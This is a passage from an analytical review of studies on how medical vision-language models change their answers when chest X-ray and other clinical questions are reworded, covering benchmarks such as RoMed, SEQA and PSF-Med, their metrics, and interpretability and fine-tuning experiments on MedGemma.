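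The pattern of gains is also odd. The same AI models wrote the training and test variants, so ordinary training on the variants should at least have taught the model their style. Jiang and colleagues used a batch size of 2, which gives the contrastive term only one unrelated question for comparison unless they pooled batches across their eight processors. In 2020, Kant and colleagues also combined a contrastive loss with an ordinary one, for questions about everyday photographs. They deliberately chose harder comparisons, such as similar questions with different answers, but their gain was much smaller. The RoMed result may be right, but another group should repeat it. The conference's page for the paper lists no link to code or data.

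A model can satisfy a loss that compares its answers across paraphrases by giving the same answer to every question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, penalised MedGemma-4B for giving different yes/no probabilities to a question and its paraphrase. With that penalty alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, and its accuracy dropped to chance. They then added a penalty for wrong answers. Training with both penalties reduced the flip rate per pair of wordings from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, and accuracy stayed about level (84.2% before, 82.3% after).

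### SEQA and its metric

Ma, Wang and colleagues released a similar method, SEQA, in *Bridging the Semantic Gaps* in April 2025, a few months before RoMed. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, each question with its image and answer, and asked for ten new questions with exactly the same meaning. They also told the model not to change the answer, which avoids RoMed's main ambiguity. Some rewordings changed the meaning anyway. One published example turns a question about the largest organ in the picture into "Which organ is most visible in the picture?", which could have a different answer on another image.

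Three older medical models, M2I2, MUMC and BiomedGPT, were tested on the reworded versions of SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The table shows the SLAKE results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | TAR-SC, reworded | Accuracy after training on rewordings | TAR-SC after training on rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2I2 | 81.2 | 64.4 | 56.8 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| MUMC | 84.9 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 72.4 |
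| BiomedGPT | 86.1 | 18.2 | 46.1 | 69.4 | 58.1 |

The losses look even larger than RoMed's, but the comparison is weak. Ma and colleagues copied the original scores from the papers that introduced the models instead of rerunning them. They call the first reworded test "zero-shot", meaning the models weren't fine-tuned on the reworded data, but they don't make clear whether the models had trained on the original SLAKE questions. If the models hadn't, much of the loss is unrelated to the wording.

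This could also explain why ordinary fine-tuning on rewordings helped by 19 points on average across both datasets here but did so little in RoMed. Some of the gain may come from training on the benchmark's images and answers for the first time.

Ma and colleagues introduced a metric called TAR-SC to measure consistency. They calculate a model's accuracy on each question's set of rewordings, then average these accuracies over all questions. In their example, a model gets three of five wordings of one question right (60%) and two of four wordings of another (50%), so its TAR-SC is 55%. Its plain accuracy is 5 out of 9, or 55.6%, which differs from its TAR-SC only because the sets differ in size.

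TAR-SC is therefore the same as CS(1), the least demanding consensus score, and says almost nothing about consistency.

Almost every question has nearly ten rewordings, so TAR-SC and accuracy should be nearly equal. On the first reworded test, MUMC's TAR-SC is 59.3% and its accuracy is 59.8%. BiomedGPT's are 46.1% and 18.2%. Differences in the number of rewordings per question can't produce a gap that large, so at least one of BiomedGPT's two numbers doesn't fit the metric's definition.

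In one example from the paper, the question is about the shape of a kidney and the correct answer is "irregular". MUMC gave that answer to six of ten rewordings, but it replied "yes" to "Describe the kidney's shape in the picture". That reply shows that the model misinterpreted the request, and is little evidence of whether it can identify the kidney's shape.

### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews MICCAI published, three reviewers gave the paper by Jiang and colleagues scores of 3, 4 and 5 out of 6, and the conference provisionally accepted it. The headings "Reviewer #2" and "Reviewer #3" are swapped in the replies, so the table pairs each reply with the objection it answers.

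| Reviewer | Objection | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weak reject) | No experiment shows why RoMed needs three levels, or in what proportions | The levels cover coarse and fine changes, in equal numbers; the effect of other proportions is future work |
| 1 | No tests on other datasets | The evaluation follows the one used for LLaVA-Med |
| 1 | No comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | A promising direction, but the paper is about improving ordinary fine-tuning |
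| 2 (weak accept) | No comparison with methods for robust question answering outside medicine | Those methods predate large language models and often need extra trainable parts |
| 2 | No analysis of which kinds of change hurt most | Future work |
| 3 (accept) | The AI models that wrote the variants may have passed on their own biases | GPT-4o corrected errors, and text changes are fairly reliable |

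The second reviewer's request for an analysis by kind of change matters most for the paper's conclusion. Large losses on the word-level variants alone would mostly remove the worry that rewording changed the correct answers, because swapping a word rarely changes a question's meaning. But if the semantic-level variants caused most of the losses, the models might have scored lower because the questions were different. Jiang and colleagues had the data to check which variants caused the losses.

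Jiang and colleagues' reply to the third reviewer is weak. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the variants, so it could easily have missed its own misreadings, and they give no error rate. The reply about methods from outside medicine is somewhat convincing for the examples the reviewer named, but less so for Kant and colleagues' similar method, which discards its one extra component after training. None of the reviewers mentioned the impossible deviations.

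### What fine-tuning had added

Both LLaVA-Med versions had been trained on the original wordings, so RoMed's variants resembled their training data less in both style and content. Li and colleagues' results for the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-Med show how much such training affects accuracy. The table compares that model's closed-question accuracy before and after nine passes of fine-tuning with the Phi2 version's scores.

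| Benchmark | Original LLaVA-Med, before fine-tuning | Original LLaVA-Med, after fine-tuning | Phi2 version, original wording | Phi2 version, RoMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-RAD | 61.4 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 63.9 |
| SLAKE | 52.2 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 71.9 |
| PathVQA | 54.1 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 64.1 |

The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but on VQA-RAD the score on reworded questions is almost as low as the larger model's score before training on the benchmark. On PathVQA about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning remains, and on SLAKE about 60%. PathVQA's machine-generated questions probably contain regularities that a model can learn in nine passes without learning any pathology. Li and colleagues point out a related weakness of all three datasets: the correct answers to test questions almost always appear somewhere in the training data.

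This supports a narrower version of Jiang and colleagues' conclusion. When a small model has been trained many times on a benchmark's training questions, much of its score can depend on the benchmark's phrasing, so 90% on PathVQA isn't a reliable measure of pathology knowledge. It is harder to tell what the model lacks. It may have learned text patterns that no longer work when the wording changes. Or it may have learned to recognise the findings but connect them only with questions in a familiar form, as the gain from contrastive training suggests for some of the answers.

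Losses this large may also be limited to models trained on the benchmarks. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that rewording questions about breast X-rays changed the accuracy of newer models, including MedGemma, by between −5.4 and +1.8 points. Their answers were less stable than their accuracy, and 3% to 38% of those about breast density changed. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines the same kind of instability in answers about chest X-rays, but mainly measures contradictory answers rather than lost points.

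## PSF-Med: changed answers about the same chest X-ray

*PSF-Med* is a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, each with several rewordings. PSF stands for "paraphrase sensitivity failure", the benchmark's term for a flip. Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan of the University of New Haven released it in February 2026 and revised it in April. The April version has 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings, on X-rays from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam.

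You need reference answers to measure a drop in score, but not to count contradictory answers. If two wordings of a yes/no question mean the same thing, one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

### Writing and filtering the paraphrases

For the February version, a GPT-4-generation OpenAI model wrote three to five paraphrases of each question. Its instructions were to keep the clinical meaning while substituting synonyms, restructuring the sentence, switching between clinical and everyday language, or varying qualifiers such as "any" and "significant".

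Two automatic filters then screened the question pairs. One used BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text, to score how similar the two questions in each pair were, and kept pairs scoring above 0.90 out of 1. The other removed inverted pairs, in which one question asks whether a finding is present and the other asks whether it can be ruled out.

Neither filter guarantees a strict paraphrase. For example, a patient with a little fluid around the lung has an effusion, but perhaps not a "significant" one. The published examples of flips also include a question about pneumothorax reworded to ask about "a collapsed lung", and one about atelectasis reworded to ask about "lung collapse". These phrases are nearly the same but refer to different conditions, since atelectasis is a loss of air inside the lung tissue and can happen without a pneumothorax.

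The current release checks more strictly that paired questions mean the same thing. According to SAIL Lab, the research group behind PSF-Med, GPT-5-mini judged every pair for equivalence, and a Claude Haiku model agreed with it on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs. Two language models can agree and both be wrong, but clinicians also audited 1,200 pairs, which goes well beyond anything Jiang and colleagues reported for RoMed.

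There is some indirect evidence that bad paraphrases weren't the main cause of flips even in February. If they had been, different models should have flipped on many of the same questions. But the correlation between two models' flips averaged only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means they flip on exactly the same questions.

### Reading the answers and counting flips

The February program searched each reply for keywords, counting words such as "present" and "visible" as yes and words such as "absent" and "normal" as no. It dropped replies that hedged, refused or mixed the two kinds of word, which made up 3.2% to 8.7% of each model's replies. The models ran without randomness, so chance variation between runs could not cause a flip.

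According to the paper, though, 20% of the February questions ask what abnormality is present and 15% ask where something is. These have no yes/no answer, yet the program dropped fewer than 9% of replies. It seems to have found a "yes" or "no" in many answers to open questions, so a harmless change in an answer's phrasing could count as a flip. SAIL Lab's leaderboard, which ranks models by flip rate, avoids this problem by using only the 12,791 yes/no questions. These make up less than half of the benchmark and have 49,932 pairs.

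The paper defines its flip rate per question, so a question counts as flipped if even one paraphrase gets a different answer. MedGemma-4B flipped on 15.6% of the MIMIC-CXR questions in February but on only 4.8% of the pairs. Its rate per question also rose with the number of paraphrases, from 12.4% with three to 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five.

The April paper still defines the rate per question, but its main table reports rates per pair. Readers who apply that definition to the table will think the models are much more stable than they are.

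### Flip rates of the open medical models

The table gives flip rates in percent, per question from the February paper and per pair from the August 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR, per question | PadChest, per question | MIMIC-CXR, per pair | PadChest, per pair | VinDr-CXR, per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-27B | 8.1 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 9.3 | 26.8 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 0.8* |
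| MedGemma-4B | 15.6 | 42.4 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| CheXagent | 32.6 | 29.2 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.9 | 58.2 | 15.6 | 0.8* | 11.6 |
| RadFM | 55.1 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 32.8 | 54.7 |
| CheXone | – | – | 8.2 | 12.0 | 11.1 |

(An asterisk marks a model that answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. SAIL Lab leaves these results out of its averages.)

The February version of PSF-Med reported rates of changed answers from 8% to 58% across six models. The April version reported 3% to 37% across nine models, though its table has ten rows. The paraphrases, the set of models and the unit of counting all changed between the two versions, so the drop doesn't show that medical models improved.

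Counting pairs instead of questions can't explain some of the differences, which are too large or in the wrong direction. MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.9% of PadChest questions in February and 13.9% of PadChest pairs in August, although counting by pairs should lower the rate. LLaVA-Rad's rate on the same collection fell from 58.2% to 0.8%. In March, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had already reported a rate of 1.5% for LLaVA-Rad on 732 PadChest questions in *Consistent but Dangerous*. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of searching its replies for keywords, which may be the main reason for the gap.

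MedGemma-4B's results on MIMIC-CXR vary almost as much. Besides the February figures of 15.6% of questions and 4.8% of pairs, Sadanandan and Behzadan have published flip rates of 14.6% for 158 yes/no questions, 42.9% for 98 questions with five paraphrases each, and 8.3% for 5,076 pairs. A flip rate depends on the questions used and how answers are read, as well as on the model, so only rates from the same run are worth comparing.

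### Synonyms and changes of framing

The February paper also breaks down the flips by type of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", caused flips 6% to 8% of the time. Changing the sentence structure caused them 10% to 15% of the time. The highest rates, 25% to 35%, came from changing the phrase used to ask whether something is present, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" The April version repeats these figures, although its paraphrases are different.

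The paper reports the same pattern for all six models, but the sizes are hard to reconcile with its other results. The February set had 0.84 presence-framing paraphrases per question. If a quarter of them had flipped, and no question had more than one, about 21% of questions would have flipped from these paraphrases alone, but MedGemma-27B flipped on less than 10%. The rates by type for MedGemma-4B have a similar problem. Weighted by how common each type is, they average above 13%, while the paper reports flips in 4.8% of pairs.

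If at least the order is right, it is evidence that missing medical knowledge isn't the main cause of flips. A model that didn't know the word "cardiomegaly" should have trouble with synonyms in particular, but synonyms caused the fewest flips. The framing changes introduce no new medical term, but they may change how much evidence a "yes" requires. For example, a faint line at the edge of the lung might be "a sign of" a pneumothorax without being enough to say that there is one.

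### Recent general models on the hardest questions

In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested five general-purpose models on the 500 hardest yes/no questions from each collection. The leaderboard, last updated on 16 August, does not include newer models such as GPT-6.2-Sol. SAIL Lab (2026) also published the leaderboard's data, which include accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages, and the flip rates are per pair.

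| Model | Flip rate, all three sets | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Accuracy, PadChest | "Yes" answers, VinDr-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 5.7 | 66.9 | 75.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 8.4 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 9.5 | 63.8 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 35.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.1 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 30.1 |

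Always giving the more common answer would score about 59% on MIMIC-CXR and 60% on PadChest. The accuracies SAIL Lab published for such models before August may be wrong, because its earlier scripts set every reference answer to "yes".

The ranking by flips is a poor guide to quality. The correct answer to the VinDr-CXR questions is always "yes", so the last column is also the accuracy. GPT-5-mini rarely flipped there because it answered "no" to almost everything, so it was almost always wrong. SAIL Lab's rule for leaving out one-sided results didn't exclude it, because the rule covers only models that answer "yes". On the other two collections alone, GPT-5.6 Sol moves from fifth place to second, flipping on 6.1% of pairs compared with GPT-5-mini's 6.3%. GPT-5-mini may have had another advantage, because it also judged which paraphrases were equivalent.

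Many of GPT-5-mini's flips would probably have happened without rewording. When SAIL Lab gave it the same questions twice, its answers changed on 7.5% of the MIMIC-CXR questions, 2.0% of the PadChest questions and 3.0% of the VinDr-CXR questions. With reworded questions, its flip rates were 11.2%, 2.4% and 5.1%, so rewording added at most four percentage points on any dataset. SAIL Lab did not repeat the questions for the other models, so we don't know how many of their flips are due to chance.

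These flip rates also limit how much of a score can depend on one wording. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 87.6% of the PadChest questions and flipped on 3.8% of the pairs. Even if every flip had turned a right answer wrong, it would have been right under both wordings about 84% of the time. On MIMIC-CXR, the same calculation lowers its score from 70.6% to about 62%. Both drops are far smaller than the 26 points that one fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Med lost on RoMed's PathVQA questions.

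### Stable answers that ignore the image

On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad almost always answers "yes", and a model that always did so would never flip. In the March test, it flipped on 1.5% of questions, and for the other 98.5% it gave the same answer with the image removed. Its accuracy was 82.6%, barely better than the 81% a program would get by always answering "yes". A hospital that checked only accuracy and flips might still choose this model.

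*PSF-Med* tests three models for milder forms of the same problem, using MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They also swapped in another patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives the results in percent, with flip rates per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Same answer with blank image | Changed answer with another patient's X-ray |
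| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.8 | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 71.2 | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 68.4 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-27B changed its answer about half as often as MedGemma-4B when a question was reworded, but it also kept its answer more often when the image was blank. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of the larger model's consistency may come from language priors.

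That may be true, but a model that reads X-rays perfectly could produce similar numbers. When asked about a pneumothorax, it would reasonably answer "no" for a blank image and for every film without one. If 85% of the films lacked the finding, its answers for the blank image and the real films would match 85% of the time. Swapping in another patient's X-ray has the same weakness, because the correct answer often stays the same. For a finding that appears on 10% of films, the correct answer differs between two random patients only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

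The paper contains a better test but hardly discusses it. If a model's consistency comes from the image, removing the image should make its answers flip more often. With blank images, the flip rate on presence questions rose from 18.2% to 44.3% for MedGemma-4B and from 9.4% to 15.2% for MedGemma-27B, but barely changed for CheXagent (28.1% to 29.3%). So the X-ray helped keep both MedGemma models' answers stable, including those of the model that supposedly depends most on text.

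### Where the model's attention fell

Attention weights are numbers in a model that set how strongly one part of the input affects how it processes another. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 200 PadChest cases in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding, and marked the tenth of each image with the highest attention weights in MedGemma-4B. That area covered an average of 8.4% of the box when the model changed its answer and 14.2% when it didn't. They take this as a sign that changed answers are associated with a failure to attend to the relevant evidence.

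A randomly placed area of that size would cover 10% of the box on average, so even the stable cases are only slightly better than chance. The stable answers may also have been about larger findings, which are easier to see. The share of the high-attention area that fell inside the box was 10.6% for flips and 29.0% for stable answers. Dividing these by the coverage figures suggests that the boxes took up roughly 13% of the image in the flip cases and 20% in the stable ones. The paper warns that attention is an imperfect measure of what a model relies on.

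### Testing the claimed trade-off

*PSF-Med* also proposes a trade-off in current models, in which those that depend more on the image and less on the text are more sensitive to wording. The direct evidence is the three models in the table above, and CheXagent doesn't fit well. It flipped the most, so it should have kept its answer least often when the image was blank, but MedGemma-4B kept its answer least often. The attention result also suggests the opposite of the trade-off, since within one model the flips were associated with less attention to the finding.

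*Consistent but Dangerous* adds results for five versions of two models, each tested on two collections. Sadanandan and Behzadan call an answer "Dangerous" if it stays the same under every wording and when the image is removed. The share of Dangerous answers had a correlation of −0.89 with the flip rate. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because an answer that flips can't be Dangerous.

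The published counts allow a fairer comparison, between the flip rate and the share of all answers that stayed the same without the image. The correlation is then −0.83, so most of the earlier correlation remains, but it depends heavily on two extreme results. LLaVA-Rad answered "yes" to nearly everything on PadChest, and MedGemma-4B flipped on 81.7% of PadChest questions from what the paper calls a "flip bank". Without these two, the correlation across the remaining eight results is −0.49.

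Fine-tuning for consistency gives mixed evidence on whether models that flip less also rely less on the image. As Sadanandan and Behzadan trained more of MedGemma-4B's layers, its flip rate on 98 MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 42.9% to 20.4% and then to 4.1%, while the share of answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 55% to 65% and then to 81%. Similar training reduced LLaVA-Rad's flips on MIMIC-CXR from 31% to 22%, but the share unchanged without the image also fell, from 79% to 68%, which is inconsistent with a strict trade-off between consistency and reliance on the image.

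A correlation could also arise without any trade-off between skills. If a model gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance, such as a new wording or a missing image, can change its answer. A model that strongly favors one answer will keep that answer in both cases.

SAIL Lab's August data provide a separate test of newer models. The table shows percentages for the hardest MIMIC-CXR questions, with flip rates calculated per pair. The last column shows how often a model's answers with and without the image would match if they were unrelated. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol answered "yes" to 72.4% of questions with the image and 17.4% without it, so unrelated answers would match 35.4% of the time.

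| Model | Flip rate | Same answer without image | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3 | 72.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9 | 37.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.9 | 52.3 | 50.3 |

The second column doesn't rise from top to bottom as it would if the trade-off held, and the correlation is close to zero (0.05). Kimi K3 flipped the least, yet its answers with and without the image agreed barely more than expected by chance. The correlations on PadChest and VinDr-CXR are −0.50 and −0.40, but five results are too few to support a conclusion, and those sets repeat the same 47 and 11 question texts across hundreds of X-rays.

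Because of that repetition, a model can score well on PadChest from the text alone. Claude Opus 5 with thinking off answered 72.0% of these questions correctly with the X-rays and 82.2% without them.

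## What happens inside a model when its answer changes

A model that answers a question correctly but gets a reworded version wrong may lack the knowledge, in which case its correct answer came from luck or from a pattern in the text. It may instead have the knowledge but fail to express it under the new wording, in which case it earned its points on the original question and its score on the reworded one understates its knowledge.

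Counting how often answers change can't separate the two cases, so some researchers look inside the model. A model processes an image and a question by computing long lists of numbers called activations. We can say the model has the knowledge a question calls for if what the films show causes its activations to differ between films with the finding and films without it. The model expresses that knowledge if its answer changes with that difference.

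### A feature that changes with the phrasing

*PSF-Med* contains the most detailed study of this kind. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 flips from MedGemma-4B's answers about MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. In each flip, both answers were clear and the two questions scored above 0.95 for similarity. The rewording changed "yes" to "no" in 94 flips and "no" to "yes" in the other 64.

Before a model answers, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If we count only those two words, a margin of m gives "yes" a probability of

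P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ),

so a margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 2 means 88% and a margin of −2 means 12%. An answer flips when rewording pushes the margin across zero.

MedGemma-4B represents each token at each of its 34 layers as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, few of which mean anything individually. To find out what changes the model's answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites such a list as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of 16,384. Each direction is a feature, and its weight measures how active the feature is. The autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time (about 77 per token here), which makes each one more likely to correspond to something people can recognise.

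Google trained this autoencoder on its general Gemma model, not on MedGemma. In their March 2026 fine-tuning study, Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that it still works on MedGemma-4B. It reproduced over 99% of the variation in the model's activations on both medical and general text.

Feature 3818 at layer 17, halfway through the model, was often among the features that changed most between the two wordings of a flipped question. The table shows how active it was for four wordings in *PSF-Med*.

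| Question | Activity of feature 3818 |
| --- | --- |
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

The first two questions share the word "evidence" but differ in tone, so the feature isn't simply a detector for that word. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that it responds to formal phrasing and that, when active, it makes the model less likely to say yes. Across the 158 flips, the change in the feature correlated at 0.71 with the shift in the margin.

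Exactly what the feature responds to is uncertain. *PSF-Med* gives "Does this show X?" as an example of casual phrasing, with an activity of only 0 to 50, but the March study measured 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" Some of the March study's pairs also contradict the idea that casual phrasing lowers the feature's activity. The feature was inactive for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" but reached 185 for "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" The March study rejects a simple split between formal and casual language, and proposes that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. That doesn't fit all the data either, because "Is there pleural effusion?" is a question about presence and leaves the feature at zero. The feature clearly responds to something about how a question is framed, but neither description of it is reliable.

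### Subtracting the feature's change

A feature can change during a flip without causing it. To test for a cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran each reworded question again and subtracted only the change in feature 3818 at layer 17:

x_patched = x_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) × d

Here x is the list of activations, f is the feature's activity and d is its direction in the dictionary. Everything else about the reworded question stays in place. They then calculated how much of the shift in the margin this undid:

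recovery = (m_patched − m_reworded) ÷ (m_original − m_reworded)

In one case from the March study, the question "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) gave a margin of 8.75, a nearly certain "yes". Asking "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same film gave a margin of −0.625, a 35% probability of "yes", and the feature rose from 0 to 268. Subtracting the feature's change raised the margin to 2.0, which restored the "yes" and recovered 28% of the shift (2.625 of 9.375).

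Across all 158 flips, *PSF-Med* reports an average recovery of 44.8% of the shift. Recovery was above half in 62 cases and below a quarter in 43. The original answer came back in only 23 cases (15%).

The gap between 44.8% and 15% arises because reversing a flip requires the margin to cross zero again, which can take anywhere from a small fraction of the shift to nearly all of it. For example, if the margin went from 1 to −3, recovering half of the shift leaves it at −1, so the answer is still "no". In at least 39 cases, the subtraction recovered more than half of the shift without restoring the answer. This can only happen if the margin was further from zero for the reworded question than for the original, so the model was less certain of its original answer in these cases.

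Two of the controls are weak because there was almost no change to subtract. Subtracting the feature's change in 158 pairs that had not flipped moved the margin by only 0.03 on average, but the feature hardly changes in such pairs (the March study found any change in just 3 of 30). The ten comparison features in the pleural effusion case also hardly changed. Switching features off completely provides a better control. Feature 11042 is about as active as feature 3818 on average, and switching it off left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4% of questions compared with 15.6%.

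So feature 3818 causes part of the shift, at least in this model. It isn't the only cause, since switching off any one of the four other features that changed most also reduced flips by at least 18%.

### Switching the feature off

Sadanandan and Behzadan then tried two ways of preventing flips on 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions. The first set feature 3818 to zero for every question, and the second rewrote every question into one template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", without changing the model. The table shows the results in percent, with flip rates per question.

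| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8 | 76.9 |
| One template | 12.4 | 77.6 |
| Both | 9.2 | 76.1 |

Switching the feature off helped most when the rewording changed how the question asked whether something was present, lowering the flip rate from 28.4% to 17.6%. For synonyms, the rate fell only from 7.2% to 5.8%. Switching the feature off also lowered the flip rate on the Spanish PadChest films, from 42.4% to 33.8%.

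The template result measures how well the rewriting program standardises questions. The model ran without randomness, so two wordings converted to the same text must get the same answer. The remaining flips (12.4%) must therefore come from questions that the program did not convert to the same text. It recognised 14 findings and their common synonyms, and left 12% of cases unchanged because nothing matched. A perfect program would remove every flip, regardless of what the model knows.

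All three changes made the answers more stable, but accuracy fell slightly. If the model had learned the correct answers and the wording had kept it from giving them, removing part of the wording's influence should have raised accuracy.

### A shifted threshold and a missing fact

A change in how readily a model says yes would explain why its answer changes with the wording. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the evidence for an effusion on a film passes a threshold. If a formal wording raises the threshold, the model will say yes less often for the same films.

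| Wording | "Yes" on the 100 films with an effusion | "Yes" on the 100 films without | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | 85 | 25 | 80% |
| Formal | 75 | 15 | 80% |

The formal wording changes 20 answers from "yes" to "no". Ten of the original answers were correct and ten were wrong, so accuracy stays at 80% while the flip rate is 10%. The model distinguishes the two groups of films equally well under both wordings. For the 20 films whose answers flip, the evidence lies close to the threshold, and neither "knowing" nor "guessing" describes the model's answers well.

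A model that had never learned what "cardiomegaly" means would behave differently. Its answers to questions using that word would be no better than chance unless something else in the question helped, and making the model more likely to say yes wouldn't fix that.

Results from *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, also suggest that MedGemma-4B has a default answer that doesn't depend on the image. When the images were removed, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", while the general-purpose model GPT-5 spread its answers over the options. A default like this can determine the answer in borderline cases, and a change in framing could strengthen or weaken it.

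If the threshold explanation is right, rewordings that activate feature 3818 should turn "yes" into "no", and rewordings that deactivate it should do the opposite. Sadanandan and Behzadan could check this with their data, but they didn't break the 158 flips down this way. One of their five published examples doesn't fit, since the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" turned a "no" about atelectasis into a "yes". They also didn't measure how switching the feature off changed the number of false alarms and missed findings. If the threshold moved, one should have risen and the other fallen.

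A threshold also can't explain everything. In the pleural effusion case, the model went from near certainty to 35%, a much larger drop than a little extra caution would cause, and feature 3818 accounted for only 28% of the shift. Much of the rest could come from a weaker link between the phrase "pleural fluid" and the finding, which would be a gap in vocabulary. The case is probably unusual, since subtracting the feature's change moved the margin by 1.31 on average, which suggests a typical shift of about 3, compared with more than 9 here.

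### Fine-tuning for consistency

The March study took a more direct route and trained MedGemma-4B to answer both wordings alike, with one penalty for inconsistency and another for wrong answers. Let p be the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the original question, p′ its probabilities under the paraphrase, and y the correct answer:

L_consistency = ½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)]

L_accuracy = −log p(y) − log p′(y)

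The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The study adds the two terms with equal weight. Three cases show why the first term alone isn't enough.

| P(yes) for the two wordings | Correct answer | Consistency term | Accuracy term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | yes | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | yes | 0 | 0.21 |
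| 0.9 and 0.9 | no | 0 | 4.61 |

The consistency term is zero in both of the last two cases, even though the model is confidently wrong in one of them. Training on this term alone could therefore leave MedGemma-4B answering "yes" to everything. The accuracy term penalises such a model heavily whenever the correct answer is "no".

With both terms, training needed only 500 pairs of questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They added these matrices to layers 15 to 19, where they came to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, and did not change the part that processes images.

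On 158 test questions (a separate set from the 158 flips), flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. The average difference in margin between two wordings dropped from 1.63 to 0.33, so the model's confidence also became more stable. On 250 PadChest questions, which the training hadn't included, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%, but that gain is too small to mean much on so few questions.

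These results show that a small change to how the model processes language can remove most flips, without any change to how it processes images. They give less support to the idea that the model already contained the right answers. If the original answer had been wrong in half of the 23 flips, and training had let the model give the right one each time, about 11 more answers would have been correct, but three fewer were. With so few questions, chance could hide a small gain, but the simplest reading is that training settled undecided cases, sometimes on the right answer and sometimes on the wrong one.

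The study also gives reason to doubt that the problem starts at layer 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan had chosen to train layers 15 to 19 because of feature 3818. On 355 other questions, training those layers reduced the difference in margin by 80%, while training the first eleven layers reduced it by 86%. They suggest that early changes prevent the sensitivity to wording from developing, while later ones have to correct it.

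### Reading the answer with a probe

Another approach is to ignore the model's answer and try to predict the correct one from its activations. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios did this for a wide range of general and medical models in *MedProb* (September 2026). They kept each model's weights fixed and recorded its activations at the last token of the input, after it had processed the image, question and answer options. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They used the layer whose probe did best on a separate validation set.

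The biggest gap was on PathVQA, the pathology benchmark. Four models from the Gemma and MedGemma families scored between 57.2% and 63.6% when prompted normally, while probes on the same models scored between 82.8% and 87.0%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models contain rich clinical knowledge and that the problem is eliciting it.

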